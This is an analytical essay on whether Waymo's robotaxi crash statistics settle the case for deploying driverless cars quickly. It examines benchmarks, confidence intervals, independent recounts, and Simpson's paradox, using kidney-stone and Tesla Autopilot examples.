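# When one favorable safety number should settle a dispute about deploying AI

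## The argument that delay costs lives, and what it assumes

The delay argument holds that an AI system that is safer on average than what it replaces should be deployed now, because more people will die if we wait. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, made a much-discussed version of it in The New York Times in December 2025, after reading the crash data that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes about its own cars. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Saving Lives, Doctor Calls It 'A Public Health Breakthrough'*, the data then covered nearly 100 million miles in four cities and showed 91% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had. The figure has since reached 95%, over 271 million miles. More than 39,000 Americans died on the roads in 2024.

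Slotkin took his comparison from medicine, where researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. "When an intervention works this clearly, you change what you do," he wrote, in a passage that NextDraft's *A Bum Steer* reprinted. He concluded that there is a public health imperative to expand driverless cars quickly. Whether road data meet the standard of such trials is a separate question.

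He also limited his claim in ways that people who repeat it tend to leave out. He did not ask for every vehicle to be replaced at once. He suggested that having 30% of cars drive themselves might prevent 40% of crashes. He was speaking only of systems as sophisticated as Waymo's, which excluded Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a system that still needs a human at the wheel. In a radio interview that month, NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he called it "serious" that Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses. Seven months later, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) described sitting in a Waymo that had halted behind a construction dumpster and wondering whether he had been too certain. In the same essay he asked for a federal rule requiring every operator to report crashes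 per mile and by location, with regulators checking the reports against police and insurance records.

Immerman (2025) went further in *Self-Driving Cars*, an essay for the venture-capital firm a16z, writing that if a mayor blocks such a system while people keep dying, it "should be treated as a moral crime". Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026) makes the delay argument in its title. The argument predates the safety data. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) lists it as perhaps the strongest objection to research on the ethics of these cars, on the grounds that anything that slows automation indirectly harms the people who die in the meantime. The chapter described the safety benefits as still speculative. They are much less so now, which is why the argument deserves a careful reading.

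### What kind of number it is

Slotkin's 91% is a headline number, meaning a single average over all uses of a system that someone offers as the measure of its safety. It comes from comparing two rates, the rate of harm with the AI system and the benchmark, which is the rate of harm without it. Each rate is a count of harmful events divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which those events could have happened, such as miles driven or patients treated. Counts without exposure can mislead, because a fleet that doubles its mileage can have more crashes even if it is driving better.

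Waymo gives an example from earlier in its record, when its cars had driven 71.1 million miles and had 34 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, or 0.48 per million miles. The human benchmark was 1.649 per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 117 such crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars had 71% fewer.

The count of 34 is partly luck, since the same cars on the same streets might have had 29 such crashes, or 41. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value 95% of the time if it were repeated many times with fresh data. For 34 events, the usual interval is about 24 to 48, which turns the 71% reduction into a range of 60% to 80%. The whole range is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation of the gap. The width of the range depends mostly on how many events the smaller record contains. Waymo gives the example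 of a school class in which 10 of 20 pupils fail an exam that 30% of the district fails. The class looks bad, but chance could still produce that result.

The interval accounts only for chance. If the benchmark didn't come from comparable roads, the interval would be just as narrow but centered on the wrong value. Waymo concedes a small version of this problem. It raises its benchmark for injury crashes to account for human crashes that nobody reports to the police, and it has no straightforward way to calculate an interval for that adjustment.

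An average also leaves out how harm is distributed across people, places and times. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet that halves total road deaths, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They grant that such a clear-cut case is unlikely. The average would be the same if the remaining deaths were scattered at random, but hardly anyone would feel the same about the two fleets.

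### The premises

The delay argument turns the average into lives by multiplication:

harm avoided = exposure × (benchmark rate − the system's rate)

Hold the system back for a year and a year's worth of that product is gone. To get from there to "deploy now", all of the following have to be true:

1. The number measures the harm that matters.
2. The benchmark is fair.
3. The average holds where deployment will spread.
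4. No group is made worse off in a way that counts against deployment.
5. No rare disaster outweighs the gain.
6. The only alternative to deploying now is waiting.

Waymo's figure bears most directly on the kind of harm and on the benchmark. Serious injury is close to what people worry about with cars, but it leaves out some harms. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) cite the San Francisco fire department's count of 74 incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Nobody has definitively traced an injury to one of these incidents, but a delayed ambulance can lead to a death, and a count of injury crashes would miss nearly all of the incidents.

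If the fair human benchmark were only half the rate Waymo uses, the 91% reduction would shrink to 82%, and the case for the cars would look much the same. Critics of the comparison therefore have to find a large error, or several that add up. Some think they can. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes the engineer Henry Liu, who objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less.

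The evidence is weaker for conditions the cars have not yet driven in. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, grants that a robotaxi may be safer on an average road under normal conditions, but asks what it will do when conditions are unruly. National estimates extrapolate even further. According to The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, cutting American traffic deaths by 80% would save more than 31,000 lives a year. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that an 80% reduction in serious crashes in a handful of cities would also hold for deaths, on every kind of road and in all weather. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get no appreciable snow. When its fleet was driving a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or some 46 a year. The figure of 31,000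 lives is extrapolated well beyond that result. It may prove accurate, but nobody has measured a reduction on that scale.

The headline number provides almost no evidence for the other premises on the list, including the one about groups. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* reports an argument by the philosopher Patrick Lin that deaths in cars might fall while deaths among cyclists rise, and that society might reject this even if total deaths fell. Waymo publishes separate figures for cyclists and pedestrians, and they are good. Those figures were needed because the 91% would have been compatible with either good or bad results for these groups.

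A safety record can also miss rare disasters, because it includes only what happened while it was being kept. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the whole fleet can develop the same fault at once, unlike human drivers. Koopman and Widen point out that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company managed to withdraw it.

The premise that waiting is the only alternative is the easiest to overlook because the debate so often takes it for granted. Waymo's question-and-answer page asks why companies should not wait until the technology is perfect, and answers with a RAND Corporation model in which earlier deployment prevents more harm. Informed critics mostly want something other than waiting for perfection. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, accepts the claim in the title and wants regulators to treat the cars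 as they treat aviation. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, proposes a set of thresholds, including that the cars do no worse than human drivers on average, and says there is no reason to hold out for perfection once a system has met them all.

Slotkin's own example of airbags shows a middle course. Early airbags inflated with so much force that they killed some people in low-speed crashes, most often children and small adults. Regulators kept airbags but let carmakers reduce the force. Even Immerman sets a condition, that the system's record be open to independent audit. So the choice is usually among several ways of deploying, and a number that compares the cars with human drivers doesn't show which is best.

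The conclusion needs all six premises. If each has a 90% chance of being true and we assume for simplicity that they are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 53%. Deployment can still be right when a premise fails, perhaps with a speed limit or in a restricted area, so the other 47% is not the chance that deployment is a mistake. But if any premise fails, the average alone doesn't justify deploying now, everywhere and without conditions.

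An advocate could answer that a list like this would cause endless delay, since nobody holds human drivers to it. Slotkin told NHPR that we accept human recklessness in exchange for mobility but want robots to be perfect. This objection has some merit, but none of the premises requires perfection. Doubt about one of them does not by itself justify refusing deployment, because refusing can also kill people.

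### Two ways to be wrong

False approval means deploying a system that does net harm, and false delay means holding back one that does net good. The Hoover Institution describes the same errors in drug regulation as type 1 and type 2, and notes that both have bad consequences for the public.

Suppose human drivers in a city would have 100 serious crashes a year on the trips that a robotaxi company wants to take over. If the company's cars would have 50, refusing to approve them for a year results in 50 avoidable crashes. If the cars would have 150, approving them for a year also results in 50 avoidable crashes.

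Regulators have more reason to fear approving something harmful than delaying something that would save lives. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* observes that officials at the US drug agency have seldom been criticized much for withholding approval, except when patients were organized and vocal, as people with AIDS were. Someone run over by a robotaxi can be identified and will probably have a lawyer, while people whom a robotaxi would have spared never find out. The delay argument is most useful here because it counts these overlooked victims of delay.

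Regulators' tendency to delay does not show whether deploying too late or too early is the more likely error in a given case, and there can also be pressure to move too fast. Koopman and Widen connect a death during testing in 2018 with hurried development. It came well before a death would have been expected at human fatality rates. The tendency to delay is a reason to check regulators' calculations, but those calculations still have to be based on evidence about the system.

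### What it takes to settle the question

A number settles a decision about deployment when no further evidence that anyone could reasonably obtain would change that decision, even though more data will nearly always change the estimate a little.

The same average reduction in risk can be enough to settle one decision but not another. Suppose a passenger in central Phoenix is choosing tonight between a Waymo and a taxi with a human driver, and cares only about arriving unhurt. Another ten million miles of data might shift the average by a percentage point or two, but the passenger would still choose the Waymo. If a northern city is deciding whether to allow the same cars on its freeways in January, however, data from a few months of supervised winter driving could reverse its decision, and the company could collect that data.

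The meaning of "reasonably" here depends on how long the evidence would take to get. The absence of evidence that would take decades to gather can't be grounds for waiting, or no question of this kind would ever be settled. But if the company already has the evidence, or could have it by spring, it needs some justification for deciding without it.

Slotkin uses "settled" in another sense when he writes that data alone have not settled the debate over driverless cars. He means that many people do not feel safe in a car that is safe. Their unease is a real obstacle, but people can stay uneasy after the evidence has settled a question, or become enthusiastic before it has. Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before each release, and it does not treat the crash comparison as proof that they are. It makes the judgment in a separate safety case, which is a structured argument, backed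 by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

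## What the number counts, and what it is compared with

The 95% figure comes from Waymo's safety hub, a web page where the company compares its crashes with those of human drivers and offers the data for download. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same places, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer), 82% fewer with any reported injury (841 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle (357 fewer).

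To get those figures, Waymo had to decide what to count and whom to compare itself with. Some of its decisions make the cars look safer and others make them look less safe. Knowing the number of crashes makes it easier to judge how much these decisions matter.

### Three crashes

If 55 crashes are 94.8% of the human total, human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes where Waymo's cars had 3. The percentages for each city also imply three serious Waymo crashes, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

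Three is a small count, but its exact 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, all far below 58. Relative to 58, that is a reduction of about 85% to 99%. The reduction for all injuries is smaller but more precisely estimated, with about 183 crashes against 1,024 expected and an interval of 79% to 85%.

When Waymo announced the June figures, it also wrote that its cars had "20x fewer" serious crashes. That ratio is much less stable than the percentage. The same three crashes are compatible with anything from 7 to 94 times fewer. One more crash would have lowered the 20 to about 14, but the 95% only to 93%.

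The headline percentage has been rising, but the number of crashes behind it has not changed. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes through December 2025 (35 fewer), and in its next update Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer through March (47 fewer). Both figures again imply three crashes, against 38 expected through December and 50 through March. The cars may be getting safer, but the rise could also be due to chance. At their earlier rate, they would have had only one or two more serious crashes by June, and there was about a one-in-five chance that they would have none.

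Paperwork is also most likely to be missing for the latest months. Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious. It has to request that report, and if the report hasn't arrived by publication, it marks the case "unknown". If three such cases later turned out to be serious, the reduction would drop from 95% to 90%. That would still be a very good result, but the data aren't precise enough to justify quoting the reduction to the nearest percentage point.

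### Which crashes count

American police grade crash injuries on a scale from no injury to "K" for killed. The grade just below K is "A", for an incapacitating injury. For human drivers, Waymo counts every vehicle in a crash where the police recorded an A or a K. For its own cars, it starts with the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It selects the reports that list the worst injury as serious or fatal, requests the police reports for those crashes, and keeps the crashes where the police recorded an A or a K.

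Waymo's crashes therefore have to pass two filters to be counted, while human crashes have to pass only one. If Waymo files a crash as "moderate" and the police grade it A, it isn't counted. This favors Waymo by an unknown amount, and with a count of three, even one missed case would noticeably change the result. The injury and airbag figures don't depend on this step, so they are worth reading alongside the 95%.

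Waymo also counts a crash only if its car was in traffic and something touched it. Police databases leave out untouched vehicles too, so the rule is the same for both sides, but it could still leave out a kind of harm that driverless cars cause more often than people do. A reporter for Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from a seven-month period, each serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In two of them, nothing hit the Waymo. One began when a routing error sent a car not cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerving around it struck a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nearly all the mistakes that the reporter attributed to Waymo involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

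The count includes crashes regardless of who caused them. In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle had run into the Waymo from behind, and rear-end collisions make up 88 of the about 183 injury crashes on the hub. The reduction in rear-end collisions is only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. The human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault, but they seem to make up a smaller share of the human total. Counting only the crashes that each driver caused would probably make Waymo look better.

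### Putting both sides on the same scale

Roughly a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, but Waymo has to report any crash in which someone even alleges an injury. In its release notes for the hub, Waymo (2025) gives the example of a rider who fell off a minibike, which then hit a Waymo car. The company counts this as an injury crash even though the collision didn't cause the rider's injuries.

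To make up for the difference, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the police count by 0.68 raises the injury benchmark by 47%. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the estimated reduction in those crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. The correction helps Waymo, and the 32% is a national estimate that may not fit each city. But leaving it out would be worse, because it would compare nearly all of Waymo's injury crashes with about two thirds of those involving human drivers.

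Neither the 95% figure nor the airbag figure includes such a correction. Any serious human crash missing from police records makes human drivers look safer than they are, which biases the comparison slightly against Waymo.

The choice of unit matters even more. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company's record counts crashed vehicles, because it includes every crash involving one of its cars. If an analyst compared that record with the 1.9 figure, a fleet that drove as well as people do would seem more than 70% worse. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* accuses Zipper of a version of this mistake in comparing deaths per mile.

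Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human-driven ones, which is right for comparing rates. But multiplying the difference between the rates by all the miles Americans drive, to get a national total, would count every two-car crash twice.

### Which streets, and whose driving

People hail taxis mostly in dense districts, where crashes are more frequent. Waymo at first compared its cars with all driving in the same counties. In October 2024, after outsiders had questioned this, it began weighting the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Waymo reported that, on the data available then, the change raised the human rate by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes. If the effect on injury crashes is still about that size, the 82% reduction would be 77% without the weighting.

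The adjustment favors Waymo and makes the comparison fairer, since a driver in downtown San Francisco faces more hazards than one in a distant suburb. Waymo can't also adjust for the time of day because its figures for human mileage are annual averages. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and the cars are safer than they look, because crash rates are higher at those hours.

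The result also depends on whose driving the cars are compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, because they are part of the status quo. That is sound for comparing the cars with traffic as it is, but the delay argument requires a comparison with the driving that a robotaxi would replace. For many trips, that would be the driving of an Uber driver at work, who is presumably sober. Waymo says there are no public data on crashes and mileage for ride-hailing drivers across the outcomes it studies. A crash rate for sober drivers is also difficult to calculate, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

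The reduction in serious crashes would shrink from 95% to 50% only if sober professional drivers had about 6 serious crashes over a distance in which the average driver has 58. Such drivers are probably safer than average, but a tenfold difference is hard to believe.

Some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a train, which is safer than any car. The Argument acknowledges this in a footnote and treats it as a question about public transit. But the delay argument is about lives saved, and a robotaxi may add risk for those passengers even if it drives more safely than every driver in the city.

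Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's cars with a safer set of human-driven cars. The comparison uses third-party liability claims, which people make after a crash injures them or damages their property. These claims don't depend on police reports, and because they concern liability, they come closer to measuring the crashes a driver is responsible for.

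Waymo (2023) announced the initial study, which covered 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix and found no bodily injury claims. This 100% reduction was barely enough to rule out an ordinary human record. Human drivers would have had only about four such claims over that distance, at the rate implied by Swiss Re's later work, and a 95% interval for a count of zero reaches 3.7.

The later study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. CleanTechnica (2025) reports 9 property damage claims and 2 bodily injury claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), these were 88% and 92% below the rates for human drivers in general, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. With only two injury claims, the interval for the 92% reduction runs from about 71%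 to 99%.

Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human drivers of newer vehicles, from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids. The reductions were 86% and 90%. People in newer cars had perhaps a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general, yet using them as the benchmark reduced Waymo's advantage by only two percentage points.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the earlier claims study relied on estimates of how far insured people drive in a year, which may be inaccurate. An error in those estimates would shift the human rate, and a database of half a million claims would not correct it. Waymo also took part in the research, so the studies check its choice of data more than they check the company itself.

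### An outside recount

The Argument quotes the journalist Timothy Lee as saying that such analyses would be more credible if they didn't come from Waymo, but that "no one else has picked up the baton". In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers, published such an analysis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that all driverless-car companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers kept 736 of these, discarding those that took place off public roads, with a human driving, or in circumstances that hardly amounted to a crash, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

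They read each incident's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. They compared these with crashes that people had actually reported to the police in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

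Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human rate was 4.06, a reduction of 68%, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 81% for crashes that injured someone. By city, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. It had 3% more in Austin (4% in the institute's news release), but that comparison rests on two crashes in about half a million miles, so the true figure could be anywhere from 87% fewer to nearly four times as many. On the hub, which now covers 21 million miles in Austin, the reduction in injury crashes there is 84%.

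The 68% and 95% figures differ mostly because they count different things. The institute's figure includes crashes that dented cars but hurt nobody, and both sources show a larger reduction for worse crashes. For injuries, their results are almost the same, 81% and 82%, although they adjust different counts. Waymo includes all of its own minor injuries and raises the human count to match, while the IIHS researchers leave the human count unchanged and remove Waymo's more trivial crashes.

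They were also cautious about what they removed. Of the 64 Waymo crashes they kept, 39 were "maybe" cases. Keeping only the 25 they were sure about would have made the reduction 88% instead of 68%.

The two sources use very different benchmarks for San Francisco. The table shows human drivers' injury crashes per million miles. The middle column shows Waymo's benchmark without its correction for unreported crashes, so that it can be compared with the institute's rate.

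| City | Waymo's benchmark | Same, without the correction | Rate in Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized region, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove more or less within the city of San Francisco during those years. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say the region is still a reasonable comparison. If the human crash rate on the streets where Waymo drove were twice the regional rate, the 35% reduction would become about 67%.

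Incomplete police records probably contribute too. Waymo stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its hub in 2025 because California's records miss many crashes that only damage property. In the institute's data, more than half of the crashes that people reported around San Francisco involved an injury, compared with under a third in Phoenix, as one would expect if many minor crashes went unrecorded. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco was 76%, but this is based on only five crashes.

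San Francisco, where the two analyses differ most, accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 33 of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. If the institute's rate is right, the table suggests how inflated Waymo's benchmark for the city is. Correcting for that would lower the expected total from 58 to about 35, and the reduction by four percentage points, from 95% to 91%.

The recount has limits too. Judging whether someone would have called the police about a crash is subjective, especially when companies have blacked out parts of the description. The researchers also relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash accounts, so they could test its method but not its raw data.

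### Empty cars and old software

A robotaxi drives some of its miles empty, on the way to its next passenger or back to a depot. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved empty cars. 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone on board.

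Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. This is a good answer to the suspicion that empty seats explain the result. But empty miles still matter to the comparison because they don't replace any travel by private car. If half of a fleet's miles were empty, it would have to drive two miles to replace one mile in a private car. The 82% reduction per mile would then be a 64% reduction per mile of travel replaced, and the 95% reduction would be 90%. The reductions would shrink less in a comparison with Uber, whose drivers also cover empty miles between fares.

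Waymo says that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% for extra driving to cancel the benefit. This arithmetic is wrong and understates Waymo's case. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

The record also combines every version of the software since 2020, because splitting the miles by version would leave Waymo with too few crashes in each group to compare. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent versions influence the result most. The pooled figure slightly understates the safety of the cars now on the road if the software has steadily improved. The older miles would also hide, for a while, any decline in safety in the latest release. The delay argument is about the cars that would be deployed next, and a pooled average is only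 indirect evidence about them.

### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them to compare, and it gives no separate figure for deaths for the same reason. It counts deaths under "serious injury or worse". This grouping is useful because a count of injuries alone would show an improvement if a system turned serious injuries into deaths.

Waymo doesn't treat its comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a deployment safe, because that average includes impaired and aggressive drivers. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's news release for the study, the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He adds that the current data collection system isn't good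 enough to monitor a large expansion.

Other companies in the same federal database illustrate his point. Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI, Tesla reported no robotaxi crashes with injuries, while Waymo reported dozens. But Waymo had driven about 100 million miles in that time. Tesla's operation was much smaller, and the company had redacted nearly everything in its crash reports that people would need to judge them. Companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for the institute to calculate a rate. Tesla's record of no injury crashes therefore can't support the delay argument without its mileage.

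## Whether the result survives being split: Simpson's paradox

A crash record can mislead even when its mileage is known, because some miles are much easier than others. The crash rate is an average over easy and hard conditions, so it depends on the mix of the two. A company that runs its cars mostly on easy roads will have a low crash rate even if the cars drive no better than people do. In extreme cases, the cars can have a lower crash rate than people overall but a higher one on both easy and hard roads. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who discussed such cases in a 1951 paper.

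### A fleet that looks safer and is worse on every road

Suppose an AI system and a group of human drivers have each driven 100 million miles, with these crashes:

| | AI system | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 18 in 90 million miles (0.20 per million) | 6 in 40 million miles (0.15 per million) |
| City streets | 20 in 10 million miles (2.00 per million) | 90 in 60 million miles (1.50 per million) |
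| Total | 38 in 100 million miles (0.38 per million) | 96 in 100 million miles (0.96 per million) |

The system has 60% fewer crashes per mile overall, but 33% more on freeways and 33% more on city streets, and all three figures are correct.

They fit together because a total rate is a weighted average of the rates on each kind of road, and the weights are the shares of miles:

total rate = (freeway share × freeway rate) + (city share × city rate)

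The AI system's overall crash rate is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 2.00 = 0.38, and the human drivers' is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 1.50 = 0.96. The system has a higher crash rate on both types of road, but its overall rate is lower because 90% of its driving is on the type where crashes are less common for both.

Reweighting corrects this by comparing both sides on the same mix of roads. On the human drivers' mix, the system's crash rate would be 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 2.00 = 1.28, which is 33% above their 0.96. On the system's mix, the human drivers' rate would be 0.285, and the system's 0.38 is again 33% higher. Human drivers could therefore cut their crash rate by 70%, from 0.96 to 0.285, by switching to the system's mix, without driving any better.

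The choice of common mix makes no difference here because the system is equally bad on both types of road. If it were better on freeways and worse in cities, the choice could determine which side looked safer. A decision about deployment should use the mix of roads in the miles the system would take over, which may differ from the mix in either record.

A system that is no safer than people on any kind of road can still look safer because of its mix of roads, but at most by the ratio of risk between the most and least dangerous roads. In the example, city miles are ten times as dangerous as freeway miles, so the mix alone could produce an apparent reduction of up to 90%. If city miles were only twice as dangerous, the mix could produce an apparent reduction of at most 50%.

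Full reversals are uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) cites simulations on randomly generated data in which they occurred at most about 3% of the time. But cars are not deployed at random, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that early use of supervised driving systems can lean toward easier roads, better weather and more attentive users, each of which would make the average look better.

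### The kidney-stone comparison

The standard real example of Simpson's paradox is a 1986 comparison of two kidney-stone treatments. Surgeons had treated 350 patients with open surgery and another 350 with a less invasive operation through a small puncture.

| | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 succeeded (93%) | 234 of 270 succeeded (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 succeeded (73%) | 55 of 80 succeeded (69%) |
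| Total | 273 of 350 succeeded (78%) | 289 of 350 succeeded (83%) |

Surgeons tended to reserve open surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with under a quarter of the puncture patients. If we reweight both treatments to the mix of all 700 patients, the overall success rates almost exactly reverse, to 83% for open surgery and 78% for the puncture. Chance could account for differences of this size in groups this small, so the study is more useful for showing how averages can mislead than for comparing the treatments.

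### When to split

In the kidney stone example the parts are right and the total is wrong, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) explains in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* why this isn't always so. He gives an example in which 40 patients take a drug and 40 do not. Half of the treated patients recover, compared with 40% of the untreated. But among men, the recovery rate is 60% with the drug and 70% without it, and among women it is 20% with the drug and 30% without. Men recover more often whether or not they take the drug, and they make up 30 of the 40 treated patients but only 10 of the 40 untreated ones. The drug looks good in the total because most of the patients who took it were men, so a doctor should go by the separate results for men and women and not prescribe it.

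Now suppose the numbers are the same, but the two groups are patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment. A drug can't change a patient's sex, but it can lower blood pressure. Here the drug is why 30 of the 40 treated patients ended up in the low-pressure group, which recovers more often, compared with 10 of the 40 untreated. It may also have a side effect that lowers the recovery rate by ten percentage points in either group. The total includes both effects, so it correctly shows that the drug helps. Splitting by blood pressure would leave out the benefit and measure only the side effect.

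An analyst can't learn which comparison to use from more data of the same kind, because the numbers are identical in the two stories. The analyst has to know what causes what. Pearl's test for whether to split by a factor, the back-door criterion, requires that the treatment not affect the factor and that splitting by it remove every association between treatment and outcome that doesn't come from the treatment's own effect. In the simplest cases, this means splitting by something that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, but not by something that the treatment changes.

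Pearl also shows that an action that raises a risk in every group must raise it overall, as long as it doesn't change the relative sizes of the groups. The invented fleet therefore can't be preventing crashes unless deploying it moves traffic from city streets to freeways.

Philosophers still argue about how to define the paradox. Dong, Cai and Zhao, for example, find it somewhat ad hoc to insist that it must involve causes. This dispute over the definition doesn't affect Pearl's advice about when to split the data.

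For cars, the posted speed limit is a good factor to split by, because companies and passengers decide which roads the cars use, and the road affects the risk. A car's actual speed is a bad factor. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit. If this prevents crashes, comparing them only with human drivers going equally fast would hide part of the benefit.

Routes are harder to classify. Waymo's location adjustment, which compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, is right as long as the passengers' destinations determine where the cars go. But if the software avoids a dangerous district that a human driver would have driven through, the system is partly responsible for the route, and the adjustment removes a real safety advantage from the comparison.

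Splitting the data further doesn't always bring the analyst closer to the truth. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again once the analyst also accounts for parents' income. A critic who finds a split that reverses an average still has to show that the factor used to split the data belongs in the comparison.

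### Tesla's Autopilot

Most of the apparent safety advantage of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, came from the roads where people used it. In 2018 Tesla began publishing the average distance between crashes each quarter, with Autopilot on and with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Through early 2021, the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot than with only those features. Noah Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of that difference came from where people used Autopilot.

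Tesla had not split its figures by type of road, so Goodall estimated the split from two other studies. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves. A larger study of 3,500 American drivers found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Assuming that this ratio also held for Teslas, he calculated a separate crash rate for each kind of road, then reweighted the results for driving with and without Autopilot to 28% freeway driving, the share in the larger study.

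He then adjusted for age. Drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average, and they make up 12% of licensed drivers but under 1% of Tesla owners. The table shows crashes per 100 million miles, averaged over the 11 quarters. The last row applies Goodall's average age correction, an increase of about 11%, to both sides.

| | Autopilot | Active safety only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla published them | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% lower |
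| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% lower |
| Adjusted for road type and age | about 49.5 | about 54.8 | 10% lower |

The age adjustment does not change the gap because Goodall used the same survey of owners for both sides of the comparison. The adjustment would matter in comparing Tesla drivers with drivers in general, but he considered that comparison impossible because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

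In two quarters of 2019, adjusting for roads reversed the comparison. From April to June, Autopilot's crash rate was 33% lower as published but 7% higher after the adjustment. Since Goodall assumed the same ratio between road types for both sides, his method implies that Autopilot's rate that quarter was higher both on and off freeways, even though its total rate was a third lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, although he had to estimate the rates for each road type. From 2020 on, Autopilot's adjusted rate was lower in every quarter, by 19% on average.

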